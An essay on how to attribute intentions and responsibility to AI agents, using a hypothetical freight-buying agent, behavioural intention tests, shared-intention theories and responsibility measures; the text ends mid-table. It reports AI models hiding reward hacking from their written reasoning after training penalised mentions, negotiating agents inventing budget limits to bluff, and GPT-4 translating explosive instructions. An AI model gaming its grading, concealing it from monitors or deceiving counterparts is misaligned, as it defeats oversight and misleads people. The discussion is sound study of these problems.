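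Their paper also addresses Davidson's climber, whose nerves loosened his grip on the rope. They argue that he had no alternative at that moment, and that an agent without alternatives does not act intentionally. They conclude correctly that he did not let go intentionally. But asking whether he could have held on at that moment is close to asking whether letting go was something he did, so their answer assumes much of what it needs to explain.

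### From beliefs to behaviour

Because investigators can rarely find out how an AI system represents a decision, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. The tester draws a diagram of the world as it is, fixes the outcome in question, and sees whether the agent changes its policy (its rule for choosing what to do). Ward and colleagues proved that this test gives the same answers as the definition based on the agent's beliefs if the agent chooses the best policy whatever the tester changes, and switches only to a policy that is strictly better.

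No current system is that consistent. The agent also has to learn of the change before it chooses. If the tester raises the licensed carrier's saving to 10% but the agent sees only the old quotes, it will pick the unlicensed carrier again, and the tester can't infer anything about the agent's intentions from that choice.

Taken alone, the behavioural definition is also very broad. A thermostat turns off the heating when sunshine warms the room, so it would count as intending the warmth. Ward and colleagues say that the definition becomes more appropriate the more a system resembles a rational agent. The test can therefore show which outcome a system's behaviour is directed at, but not whether the system has intentions at all.

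### Tests on game-playing agents and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin, normally at the right-hand end of the level. Lauro Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent on such levels, and then put the coin directly in front of it. The agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. It had apparently learned to reach the end.

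Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many different places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was right in front of it. On the behavioural definition, this agent intended to get the coin. In an ordinary level, both agents run to the right and collect the coin, so a recording of a normal game would not distinguish them. Their behaviour differs only when someone moves the coin. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the coin was one of several reasons for the first agent's behaviour, because testing every combination of outcomes is impractical.

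Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In one conversation, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They took this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help.

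In another test, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user suggested a banana but continued if the user suggested an apple, so it had intended to get the word "banana" and not just any fruit. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first hinted at monkeys, then moved on to bananas once the user had said "monkey". The test thus detected an intermediate goal as well as the final one.

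In the most instructive case, the test failed. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped helping once the user had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues consider two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive, much as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or it may have recognised the text from the start, and the added sentence changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm.

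On either explanation, the extra sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. The same could happen in the heart-attack conversation, because a user with an ambulance on the way is in less danger from relying on aspirin alone. Telling the freight agent "You will save 10% with either carrier" may also make it suspicious. Changing the figures in the quotes would be safer than announcing the change, and the tester should try several wordings for anything that has to be in the prompt. The GPT-4 conversations are demonstrations, and Ward and colleagues do not report how often each response occurred over repeated runs.

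### Persistence and bargaining

Gervais and Nay ran two later experiments in 2026 to look for the signs from which courts infer intent. In the first, they asked an AI agent to build a working web server with a login system, and sabotaged its attempts. Software it needed was missing, it lacked permission to write files, other programs occupied the network ports, and its configuration became corrupted midway. They ran 50 trials, randomly varying the order and severity of the failures, and logged the agent's actions and intermediate reasoning.

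When a command failed, the agent usually tried another approach, sometimes in a different programming language, and almost never repeated the command. It completed the task most often when all four kinds of failure occurred together. Gervais and Nay's explanation is that it then had to abandon the failing approach completely. In some of the trials it gave up on, it had written complete code that the sabotage prevented it from running. It did not switch to a different goal in any of the 50 trials, though the true rate could still be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence.

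This is good evidence of persistence, which differs from intention in Ward and colleagues' sense. Gervais and Nay blocked the agent's routes to its goal, while Ward and colleagues' test achieves the goal for the agent by another route. To combine the two, a tester could tell the agent partway through that a suitable server is already running. An agent that wanted a working server would stop, while one just following a pattern of building software might continue.

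The second experiment put two AI agents on opposite sides of a negotiation over a software licence. One was told to keep costs low, stay flexible and get access to the source code. The other was told to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template or a list of tactics. All 100 negotiations ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half the permitted rounds, and the agents came up with contract terms that were not in their instructions. They also bluffed, inventing budget limits and cost constraints.

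The buying agent may have claimed a budget limit to deceive the seller, or only because buyers usually do so in the many negotiations in its training texts. To test this, researchers could tell the agent that the seller already believes in the limit and will charge the same price whatever the agent claims. If the agent stops bluffing, it had bluffed to influence the seller. If it continues, the bluff may have been only a habit.

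Gervais and Nay say that their experiments do not establish consciousness or moral agency, and that controlled trials do not represent all AI systems. They also do not name the model they tested, and they give few exact figures. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, designed and ran the experiments and made the first evaluation of the results with little human direction. An AI evaluator might overlook the same things as the agent it was judging, so it would help if people checked a sample of the logs, especially for goal changes.

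### Scoring intention by degrees

Ward and colleagues' definition gives a yes-or-no answer, but a system that acts under uncertainty can make an outcome more or less likely. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, proposes two numerical measures for such systems, called "agency" and the "intention quotient". They are meant for investigating unintended harm after an autonomous system has caused it. The investigator reviews what the system did and generates counterfactual versions of the events as further evidence.

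A simple score of this general kind compares how likely the system made an outcome with how likely it could have made it:

score = (actual probability − lowest possible probability) ÷ (highest possible probability − lowest possible probability)

Suppose a freight agent would pick an unlicensed carrier in 5% of simulated runs if it chose as carefully as possible, and in 95% if it chose as carelessly as possible. If its actual method picks one in 86% of runs, its score is (86 − 5) ÷ (95 − 5), or 0.9. The gap of 90 percentage points also matters, because it measures how much the agent could affect the outcome. If the agent had no access to the register of licences and could move the figure only between 40% and 42%, even a score of 1 would mean very little.

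An agent that always takes the cheapest offer would score high whenever the cheapest carriers lack licences, so a high score does not show that the agent wanted an unlicensed carrier. The score helps separate an agent that steadily steers towards a result from one that reached it by bad luck, but an investigator still needs Ward and colleagues' test to tell an aim from a side effect.

### Written reasoning as evidence

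Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but reading it may not be a reliable substitute for running experiments. Training shapes the reasoning as well as the actions, and can change one without improving the other.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident of this kind at Google. The company meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, also known as reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a weakness in the grading. By mistake, it also applied the penalty to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the model had not become more honest, as the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

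Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the same training. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. It was a small run and not part of any model Google released. Even at the end, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning was still somewhat informative.

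The accident suggests that investigators should treat an admission differently from silence. If the freight agent's reasoning includes "no licence, but the price is better", that is fairly good evidence that the agent knew the licence was missing, because training rarely rewards a model for inventing such an admission. If the reasoning never mentions the licence, the agent may have missed the problem or may have learned not to write about such things. An investigator can then rerun the task with a note in the quotes that makes the missing licence impossible to overlook. If the agent still picks the same carrier, ignorance probably does not explain its first choice.

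Even an admission leaves the agent's reasons uncertain. GPT-4 wrote that it needed to make the user say "monkey" before "banana", but its change of hints once the user had said "monkey" is better evidence of that intention. Written reasoning is most useful for suggesting which outcomes to test.

### Where the intention came from

Even if repeated tests showed that the freight agent intended the saving, they would not show whether the intention was the agent's own or one that people had given it. Ward and colleagues attribute GPT-4's concern for the heart-attack patient to fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which OpenAI taught it to be helpful and harmless. Its pursuit of the word "banana" came from the prompt, but the test treats both in the same way.

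Varying the prompt and the standing instructions can help trace an aim to the buyer, the deployer or the developer, but an aim that comes from training may not be one the developer wanted. The first CoinRun agent's developers rewarded it for collecting coins, but it learned to run to the end of the level instead.

Rerunning the agent cannot show whether an aim acquired in training can become the system's own, because Keshet and his opponents would both expect the agent to switch to the licensed carrier as soon as that carrier saves more. Gervais and Nay think the law can do without an answer to this question, because it already attributes intentions to companies, and all of a company's intentions come from people.

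## When the intention is formed by person and machine together

In the original freight case, the buyer wanted a 10% saving and the AI agent found a way to get it. But people also turn to AI systems before they know what they want, and the aim then develops during the exchange. When a person and a machine have each formed part of the purpose behind a result, its intentionality is mixed.

### From a vague request to a signed memo

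The following version of the freight case is also constructed.

A buyer asks an AI agent to do something about freight, without giving a figure or a deadline. The agent reviews a year of invoices and proposes giving all the company's loads to one carrier on a one-year contract, which would save 10%. The buyer had never considered a single carrier. She likes the idea because one carrier could deliver on fixed days, and she tells the agent that this matters more to her than the saving. The agent drops the cheapest carrier, finds one that guarantees Tuesday and Thursday deliveries and saves 7%, and drafts a memo recommending it as a way to reduce warehouse overtime. The buyer never mentioned overtime, but she thinks it is a good point and signs.

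The plan is now to have freight arrive on fixed days so that the warehouse needs less overtime. Neither side started with this aim. The proposal to use a single carrier made the buyer think of fixed days, and her preference for fixed days led the agent to consider overtime.

Human planning allows for this. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008) describes plans as typically partial, meaning that people settle on an outline and work out the details later. Someone can decide to spend a week in Rome and choose the hotel later. In the original freight case, the goal was fixed and the agent filled in the details. Here the request left the goal itself open, and a suggestion about means prompted the buyer to decide what she wanted from freight.

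Influence alone does not make an intention mixed. If a brochure gives someone the idea of going to Crete, the holiday is still that person's plan. Unlike a brochure, the agent responded to the buyer's revision with one of its own and added a purpose she had not thought of. But a good shop assistant does both too, and we still say the customer decided what to buy. The dispute is over whether the buyer's signature made the whole purpose hers, or whether some of it belongs to the agent, to the two of them together, or to nobody.

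### The system as an instrument

*Instrumental Robots* (Köhler 2020) compares AI systems to working animals, such as police dogs that find drugs and cattle that pull ploughs. Köhler accepts a functionalist view of the mind and allows that AI systems have intentions. In his view, even AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, represents the board and aims to win. But he keeps the machine's aim separate from the user's. The passenger in a driverless car, for example, intends to use the car to get home, while the car intends to drive to a certain address.

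Other versions of this account attribute less agency to machines. *Transforming Agency* (2024) distinguishes an operation, which a mechanism carries out and outsiders interpret as serving a final goal, from an action, whose purpose comes from the agent itself. It reserves "task" for work that can be either. Writing the memo was a task in this sense, because it was an operation when the AI agent did it but would have been an action if the buyer had done it herself. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* similarly holds that a system's apparent goals come from programmed or trained objectives, and that people authorise and limit its work.

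On the instrument account, the buyer intended fixed delivery days and less overtime, and she used the agent to work out how to get them. The comparison with animals suits the original freight case better than this one, because a police officer decides to search for drugs before the dog starts, and the dog does not suggest searching for something else. A defender can reply that a new oven may give someone the idea of baking bread, and the intention to bake is still entirely the cook's. That is a good reply for everything the buyer considered and accepted, but it does not cover the paragraph on overtime if she skimmed the memo and missed it. Köhler could say that the agent had its own purpose in writing that paragraph, while anyone who denies that machines have purposes would have to say that nobody had a purpose in writing it.

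### Agency extended through the system

*Composite Intentionality and Responsibility for an Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Redaelli, 2022) discusses Allan Hanson's example of rescuers who use a rope to save a child who has fallen into a well. The rope is plainly only a cause of the rescue. Redaelli thinks it is harder to tell the person's part from the equipment's when the equipment can make decisions and change its behaviour in unforeseen situations. Hanson holds that the agent in such cases is the whole combination of person and machine. On this view, the freight plan's author would be the buyer together with the software.

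In *Extended human agency*, Noller (2024) argues that an AI system always needs people to give it a purpose, which it can then extend. He builds on a 1998 paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that a notebook can be part of a forgetful person's memory. Noller adds that AI systems also take in human purposes from their training data, because people write to persuade, complain and explain. The agent may have brought up overtime because managers had made the same point in thousands of earlier memos.

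The notebook comparison fails here because a notebook gives its owner back what she wrote in it, whereas the agent gave the buyer something she had never put in. She had asked it to do something about freight, which gave it hardly any purpose to extend. The managers whose memos ended up in the training data wanted to cut overtime in their own warehouses and intended nothing about this contract. Noller's account works better for the later part of the exchange, when the buyer already wanted fixed days and the agent looked for a carrier that offered them.

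### A composite intention

Peter-Paul Verbeek, a philosopher of technology, gives machines a larger role. According to Redaelli, he starts from two senses of "intentionality", the ability to form intentions and the mind's directedness at the world. Verbeek argues that the first depends on the second, because people have to interpret their situation before they can intend to change it. Technologies influence that interpretation and steer what people do, and Verbeek regards this as the technologies' own directedness. He calls the combination of a technology's directedness and a person's "composite intentionality".

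His main example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. Because a scan can reveal many defects before birth, it makes the fetus a possible patient and the parents people who may have to make a very hard decision. Redaelli argues that with AI, which adapts to its circumstances, composite intentionality results from combining person and machine and is more than the sum of the two.

The freight plan developed in much the same way. The agent's first proposal was about carriers, so the buyer treated freight as a question of which carrier to use. If the agent had begun with the warehouse timetable, the buyer might have changed the shifts and kept all her carriers. Combining the goals each side started with would not produce the final plan.

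Verbeek's account describes how an intention becomes mixed more convincingly than the others do, but it is less convincing about whose intention results. A scanner can change which decisions parents face without being committed to any plan, and the parents still make the decision. Verbeek may be right that forming an intention depends on directedness, but it does not follow that everything that contributes to the directedness also contributes an intention. For example, people must be awake to form intentions, but the coffee that keeps them awake does not contribute an intention.

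### Bratman's conditions for a shared intention

Perhaps the buyer and the agent share the intention as two people would. Bratman imagines two friends walking down Fifth Avenue together while a stranger walks beside them. All three keep pace and avoid bumping into one another, but only the friends share an intention to walk together. For Bratman, this shared intention consists of the friends' individual intentions, connected in the right way. He names seven elements, which the table applies to the freight memo.

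| Bratman's condition | The two friends | The buyer and the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Each intends the joint activity | Each intends that they both walk | She intends to get a memo; the agent may aim to produce one that satisfies her |
| The intentions interlock | Each intends the walk to come about partly through the other's intention | She relies on the agent's work, whether or not it has intentions |
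| Each intends their plans to fit together | If one wants to go by the park and the other doesn't, they look for a route that suits both | The agent changed its plan to suit her, and she built hers on its proposal |
| Each is disposed to help | One waits while the other ties a shoelace | The agent offers help readily; she would send it a missing invoice |
| Each intention lasts only while the other does | If one gives up the walk, the other no longer intends that they walk together | The agent stops if she cancels; if it fails, she can use another system |
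| Each responds to the other | They adjust their pace and direction | Each revised the plan after hearing from the other |
| All this is common knowledge | Both know it, and know that the other knows | It is disputed whether the agent knows anything of the kind |

The second condition excludes what Bratman calls the mafia case, in which two people each intend that they go for a walk together, but each plans to force the other to come. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* illustrates the third condition with two people who both intend to paint a house together. One plans to paint it all green and the other all purple, so they don't yet share an intention to paint it.

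The agent's behaviour fits several of the conditions quite well. Köhler's objection concerns the first. A driverless car has to take its passenger to the destination, but neither of them has to intend that they drive there *together*. The same seems true of the memo. If a tester told the agent that a colleague had already written a suitable one, the agent would have a reason to continue only if it wanted to write the memo with the buyer. Many office workers would stop at that point, but that only suggests that much of what people call teamwork is not shared in Bratman's sense.

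Bratman leaves out cases in which one party has authority over the other, such as an orchestra with a conductor, so his conditions may seem wrong for a machine that takes instructions. Köhler therefore also considers an extension by the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro, in which subordinates adopt orders as part of their own plans and revise those plans to fit. This describes the agent's behaviour well, but Shapiro still requires both parties to intend the joint activity.

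Köhler presents the conditions as both necessary and sufficient, but Bratman claims only that they are sufficient and allows that an intention might be shared in other ways. So failing the conditions does not prove that the buyer and the agent share no intention. The main rival accounts, however, are even less favourable to machines. Margaret Gilbert holds that people who act together owe it to each other to do their parts, and Köhler infers that only moral agents could have such obligations. John Searle bases joint action on "we-intentions", which he considers a basic biological phenomenon. On his view, someone who thinks he is helping to push a stalled car has a we-intention even if the other person is only stretching before a run. The buyer could likewise have a we-intention about the memo even if the agent had no corresponding intention.

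Even if a person and a machine shared an intention, their team would not thereby have a mind of its own. Bratman accepts that a pair can jointly cause something, but thinks that anything with an intention must also have a fairly coherent set of other attitudes. Two people walking together do not usually have such a set as a pair.

### Whether people collaborate with what they design

Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson think that even the word "collaboration" is misleading here. The summary of their argument in CASSIS's *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), from a research centre at the University of Bonn, runs roughly as follows:

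1. Collaborators have, or behave as if they had, a similar status as agents who can act intentionally or bear moral responsibility.
2. An AI system may have considerable freedom over means, but at least one human being always chooses its ends.
3. Therefore people do not collaborate with AI systems.

They add that whoever chooses the ends may have different interests from the person using the system. They regard the AI "co-worker", which an employer usually owns, as an extension of capital rather than labour. In the freight plan, if the deployer's standing instructions told the agent to prefer long contracts, the one-year term would reflect the deployer's purpose. The buyer would then have mixed her intention with another person's, and she might mistake that person for a helpful machine.

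The claim that humans always choose the ends is harder to assess. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) respond to it with an example in which someone asks an AI system for a report on climate policy. After looking at recent research, the system moves the focus from the cost of reducing emissions to the ethics of adapting to a warmer world. They argue that the person set the broad task but the system settled the specific objectives.

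Evans and her colleagues could reply that the new focus is still a means to the report the person asked for. But they could say this of any sub-goal, since every sub-goal serves some more general goal, and the more general a goal is, the less it determines. A person chose the goal "Do something about freight", but it left almost everything in the memo open. Their stronger point is that the status of collaborator belongs to someone who can answer for a share of the work, regardless of who thought of which goal.

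### Agency as a relation

Another tradition, in sociology and anthropology, rejects the search for an individual owner of the action. The French sociologist Bruno Latour counted as an actor anything that makes a difference, including a hammer, a rug or a device that closes a door. On this view, the freight plan came from a network of the buyer, the agent, the invoices, the warehouse timetable and the company's rules on signing. This is useful because it draws attention beyond the two obvious participants. But making a difference is only causal agency. The timetable has as much of that as the buyer does, although the buyer, unlike the timetable, wanted something.

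Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, criticise Latour on other grounds. They follow the sociologist Monica Casper, who warned that ascribing agency to objects can divert attention from the people with power over them. They regard agency as a status that people give to one another, and sometimes to machines, depending on the situation. They therefore think it makes no sense to say that AI systems have "more" agency than before, as an agency profile might. They would rather study when people begin to treat a system as an agent. Some languages with ergative marking provide direct evidence of this. They give "the boy" a different ending or particle in "the boy threw the rock" than in "the boy fell". In Samoan, such markings can show whom a speaker regards as the agent.

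People could easily attribute the freight plan to different parties. A warehouse manager who enjoys the quieter Mondays may thank the buyer, and the buyer may tell an auditor that the agent chose the carrier. Timaite and Castelle are particularly suspicious of developers, who could avoid blame by persuading the public that their products act on their own.

Some attributions are false, however. If the log shows that the buyer typed in the carrier's name herself, she told the auditor something untrue, even if the auditor believed it. It is untrue because of what happened before anyone attributed the choice. Timaite and Castelle's approach is better suited to explaining why people call something an agent than to finding out who chose the carrier. *Behind the Paper* takes a milder relational view, in which action is spread across people, AI systems and governance structures. On this view, an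 investigator can still ask what each of them did.

### Asking the person why

A simpler way to find out how much of the plan is the buyer's is to ask her about it. Elizabeth Anscombe held that people who act intentionally know what they are doing and why without having to watch themselves. She called this practical knowledge. Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, take three criteria from a later summary of her view:

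- People act intentionally only if they know they are doing it.
- They know this without observing their actions.
- They don't need observation to explain why they are acting.

Their example is a man sketching a robot. If someone asks why he is moving his pencil, he can say at once that he is drawing a robot. He then lets an AI tool draw the arm. If someone asks why the arm has that shading, he can only say that the tool did it that way. If he had used watercolour, which also spreads unpredictably, he could have explained the result by his technique.

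The buyer can take the same test if she answers before rereading the memo. She can say that the plan uses a single carrier so that freight comes on fixed days. If she took in the point when she signed, she can add that fixed days matter partly because they will reduce overtime. But she may have no idea why the contract lasts one year. The test gives a separate result for each part of the plan, so it can show that she intended the single carrier and the fixed days but not the length of the contract.

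Forming an intention with a machine also separates selecting from making. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, a study of AI-generated art, describes people who work like directors, judging and combining what the system produces without specifying every detail. Such a person can explain why she kept one picture and rejected nine others, but may be unable to explain why its sky is green.

The buyer could study the memo overnight and recite its reasons for a one-year term the next morning, as could an auditor. Messages the buyer wrote before the agent produced its draft are better evidence of what she had in mind. If she read the reasons before signing and signed because of them, they were her reasons for approving the term, though not for proposing it.

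People can also act intentionally without knowing the whole plan. A sailor hauling a rope in a storm may know only that the captain needs it done. The philosopher Ben Laurence explains that a sailor who is asked why can refer the question to someone suitably placed who knows. Zhang and Varshney deny that anyone can defer to an AI system in this way. They follow Sebastian Rödl, for whom acting together requires each partner to be aware of the other's awareness, and they assume that AI systems are not conscious.

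They do not defend that assumption, but much of their conclusion holds without it. Deferring to a partner helps only if the partner knows the real reason, and the reasons an agent gives may not be why it made its choice. The buyer could instead defer to the deployer, if someone there had told the agent to prefer one-year contracts. If no one can explain the term, there is no good evidence that any person intended it.

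### Fluid agency and the unmappability claim

The buyer and the agent exchanged only a few messages. If they had worked together for months, it would be much harder to say who contributed what. Mukherjee and Chang think it would be practically impossible, because current AI systems have what they call fluid agency. Their behaviour is:

- Stochastic: chance affects each of many steps, so small differences early on can lead to very different results.
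- Dynamic: the system responds to each request in the light of what both sides have already said.
- Adaptive: the system picks up the user's preferences from feedback, without explicit instructions.

They contrast such systems with a simple image generator. Its pictures are unpredictable, but it always turns a prompt into a picture. A research agent also chooses what to do. In an earlier version of the argument, *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2025) describes two hypothetical researchers who ask an agent how well climate policy works. One receives a report based on economic models and the other receives one on political feasibility, because the agent came across different journals.

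Their main example is a scholar who uses a research agent such as OpenAI's Deep Research. She chooses the topic, and the agent finds the sources and decides how to analyse them. If she keeps preferring peer-reviewed articles, it starts to favour them without being told. If she has often asked about comparative constitutional law, it may add foreign court decisions to a report on something else, even though she didn't ask for them. She may then give new instructions that build on the addition. Any resulting insight could come from the agent's initiative, its imitation of her, or her own thinking in response to its draft.

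Mukherjee and Chang call the difficulty of tracing such elements to either the person or the machine "unmappability", and base a proposal for copyright, patent and liability law on it.

### Missing records or impossibility in principle

They do not always make the same claim. In 2025 they described attribution as practically impossible "in many cases". The 2026 version calls unmappability "fundamental" and the contributions "irreducibly" entangled, and adds that even a perfect log could not show where an idea came from. But it still defines unmappability as a practical impossibility, and it limits the legal proposal to cases where the origin remains unclear after reasonable efforts to record it.

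Some of their examples are only about poor records or secrecy. Under Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, the government issued more than 400,000 unlawful welfare debts, and officials could not reconstruct how particular debts had arisen. But the scheme used simple arithmetic to average people's incomes, and proper records would have shown how it reached each figure. In Houston, the school district used a proprietary algorithm to score teachers, so they could not effectively challenge scores that threatened their jobs. Access to the calculation would have helped them.

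The scholar's case is harder, but an experiment could settle part of it. Someone with the model and the full history could submit the final request 100 times with her earlier questions about constitutional law and 100 times without them. If foreign court decisions appeared in 80 of the reports with those questions and in 5 of those without, the addition depended largely on her. If they appeared in 80 of each, it probably came from the model's training or the request itself. Chance variation between reports makes the experiment more laborious, but not impossible. Mukherjee and Chang are right that a log alone can't show such dependence, but it can make the experiment possible if the developer hasn't withdrawn the model.

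Nobody can do the same with the scholar, because no experiment can return her to the moment before she read the first draft to find out whether she would have thought of foreign law anyway. Some of what cannot be traced in joint work is therefore due to the person, and better logging of the machine will not remove it.

Even complete information would not settle whether some decisions were the buyer's idea. Suppose the foreign decisions appear only when the agent has her earlier questions and runs on this particular model. Both are then but-for causes, and there may be nothing more to learn about how the decisions got into the report. The decisions were her idea if it is enough that her questions led to them, but not if she had to think of them first. Further evidence would not decide between these standards. In this limited sense the unmappability is a matter of principle, but it does not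 prevent an investigator from finding out who first proposed a single carrier, or whether the agent would have mentioned overtime if the buyer had never asked for fixed days.

### Separating two human authors

The contributions of two people who write together can be just as hard to separate. They develop ideas in conversation, forget who said what and write over each other's drafts. They usually have no full log, and nobody can rerun either of them. In these respects, the buyer's and the agent's contributions are easier to separate than those of two colleagues.

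People's sense of control is unlikely to distinguish human agency from AI agency. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* compared people working with artificial partners and with human ones, where both kinds of partner had equivalent roles and performed equally well. Participants felt about as much agency in both cases, although they assigned less responsibility to the artificial partners.

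When two people write a text together, an investigator can question both of them. Each can explain why a passage is there and dispute the other's explanation. They may misremember, but they normally know what they were trying to write.

Failing to separate the contributions also matters less when both contributors are people. If two colleagues cannot remember which of them thought of fixed delivery days, one of them still did, and both may now intend it. If nobody can tell whether an idea came from the buyer or the agent, it may be uncertain whether anyone intended it at all. It is therefore often more useful to find out whether the buyer knew about a feature and wanted it than who thought of it first. She knew about the fixed days and wanted them, so a person intended them, whatever their origin. If she never noticed the one-year term and nobody else had asked for it, only the agent could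 have intended it.

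## Measuring how much each side contributed

An investigator who knows what the buyer and the agent each did may still want to know how much each contributed. A company may want to know whether its human reviewers make any difference, and a teacher may want to know how much of an essay is the student's own work. Researchers have proposed several measures, but these can give very different results for the same events, mainly because they compare what happened with different alternatives.

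### The but-for test

An investigator applies the but-for test by asking whether the outcome would still have happened if one party had not acted. In the original freight case, both the buyer's instruction and the agent's choice count as but-for causes.

The but-for test fails when either side alone would have been enough to produce the outcome. Suppose the company's rules let both the buyer and the agent sign contracts, and both sign with the unlicensed carrier at the same moment. Either signature would have bound the company without the other, so neither is a but-for cause, although the company has the contract because of them. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, describe the same problem in an election won 11–0. No single vote changed the result, so by this test no vote caused it.

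The test also fails when one act produces a result that another act would have produced later. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, so Suzy's throw is not a but-for cause, even though it broke the bottle. The same would be true if the agent signed the contract on Wednesday and the buyer, not knowing this, signed a duplicate on Thursday.

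### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern measure how close each act came to being decisive:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the outcome to depend on this act. An act that was not a cause has a degree of 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have had to switch sides before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, k is 0, and each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

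For a joint case, suppose the company's rules require both signatures on every contract. If either were missing, there would be no contract, so k is 0 and the buyer and the agent each have a degree of 1. For a redundant case, suppose one signature is enough and both sign at once. The buyer's signature would have been decisive with one change, the agent not signing, so k is 1 and her degree is 1/2. The agent's degree is also 1/2, for the same reason.

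The bottle example is harder because Suzy's degree of responsibility depends on what we may imagine. Billy's degree is 0, because his rock never hit the bottle. Suzy's is 1 if we may imagine that Billy threw and his rock still did not hit the bottle, since whether it broke then depended only on her. Chockler and Halpern point out that this is an odd thing to imagine about an accurate throw. If we rule it out, we have to imagine that Billy never threw, which counts as one change and lowers Suzy's degree to 1/2. Likewise, an agent that signed on Wednesday could score 1 or 1/2, while the buyer who signed the duplicate on Thursday would score 0.

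The scores also depend on the investigator's model of how the causes fit together. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) uses the example of a forest fire that starts after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. Either would have been enough if the wood was dry, but the fire needed both if it was wet. Halpern accepts that there may be no single right model, and thinks people who disagree about a cause should argue about which model fits the world better. For the freight contract, this argument should be quick to settle, because the company can look up its own rules on signing.

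Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, so they are not shares. When the company needs both signatures, they add up to 2. They also don't reflect the size of each contribution. Chockler and Halpern imagine a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses after one person leaves 900 pounds of garbage on it and another leaves 100. Both people get the same score. (Chockler and Halpern put it at 1/2, but by their own formula it should be 1, since removing either load would have prevented the collapse.) Similarly, the only voter in a 1–0 election scores 1, and so does each winning voter in a 100–99 election, although responsibility seems more thinly spread in the larger one. Chockler and Halpern suggest that the Shapley value could help distinguish such cases.

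### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced this measure in 1953 for games in which players can form groups. Imagine the parties joining the work one at a time, and note how much the result improves when each one joins. The improvement may depend on who is already there, so the calculation covers every possible order:

a party's share = the average, over all orders of joining, of (result once the party has joined − result just before)

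Suppose the buyer and the agent together cut freight costs by 10 percentage points. Working alone, the buyer would have saved 2 points. Without the buyer, the agent would have saved nothing, because nobody would have asked it to. If everything else were the same but the deployer had given the agent a standing instruction to look for cheaper carriers, the agent would have saved 6 points without the buyer.

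| Order of joining | Buyer adds (no standing instruction) | Agent adds (no standing instruction) | Buyer adds (standing instruction) | Agent adds (standing instruction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer first | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Agent first | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The buyer's share falls from 6 points to 3, although she typed the same prompt, the agent chose the same carrier and the company saved the same amount. The two cases differ only in what the agent would have done without her prompt.

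The shares also depend on whether "without the agent" means that the buyer works by hand or that she uses a rival product. If a rival would have saved 9 points, and the agent would again have done nothing unprompted, the buyer's share is 9.5 points and the agent's is 0.5. The deployer could also count as a party and claim part of the credit, because it wrote the standing instruction. If the instruction has no effect without the agent and adds nothing once the buyer has asked, the three shares are 4 points for the buyer, 5 for the agent and 1 for the deployer.

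Still, the Shapley value is a strong candidate for the fair way to divide a result once everyone has agreed on the comparisons. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) explains that it is the only method that satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. The shares add up to the whole result, parties that contribute in the same way get the same share, and a party that never adds anything gets nothing. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) relies on this last property to divide responsibility among several agents. Under the but-for test, the shares need not add up to the whole. Without the standing instruction, removing the buyer would lose all 10 points and removing the agent would lose 8, so the test would assign 18 points of credit for a 10-point saving.

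With two parties, each gets credit for what it would have achieved alone plus half of the extra that they achieve only together. The equal split is a convention, and *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) keeps the extra separate instead. It divides what a person and an AI system together reveal about an outcome into four parts: what only the person supplies, what only the system supplies, what either could supply, and what comes only from the combination. A person's own knowledge belongs to the combination if it affects the outcome only because the AI drew it out, as when a buyer realises that she wants fixed delivery days only after hearing the agent's proposal.

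The Shapley value also hides a difference that matters for safety, as the three versions of the signing show.

| How the company came to be bound | But-for causes | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
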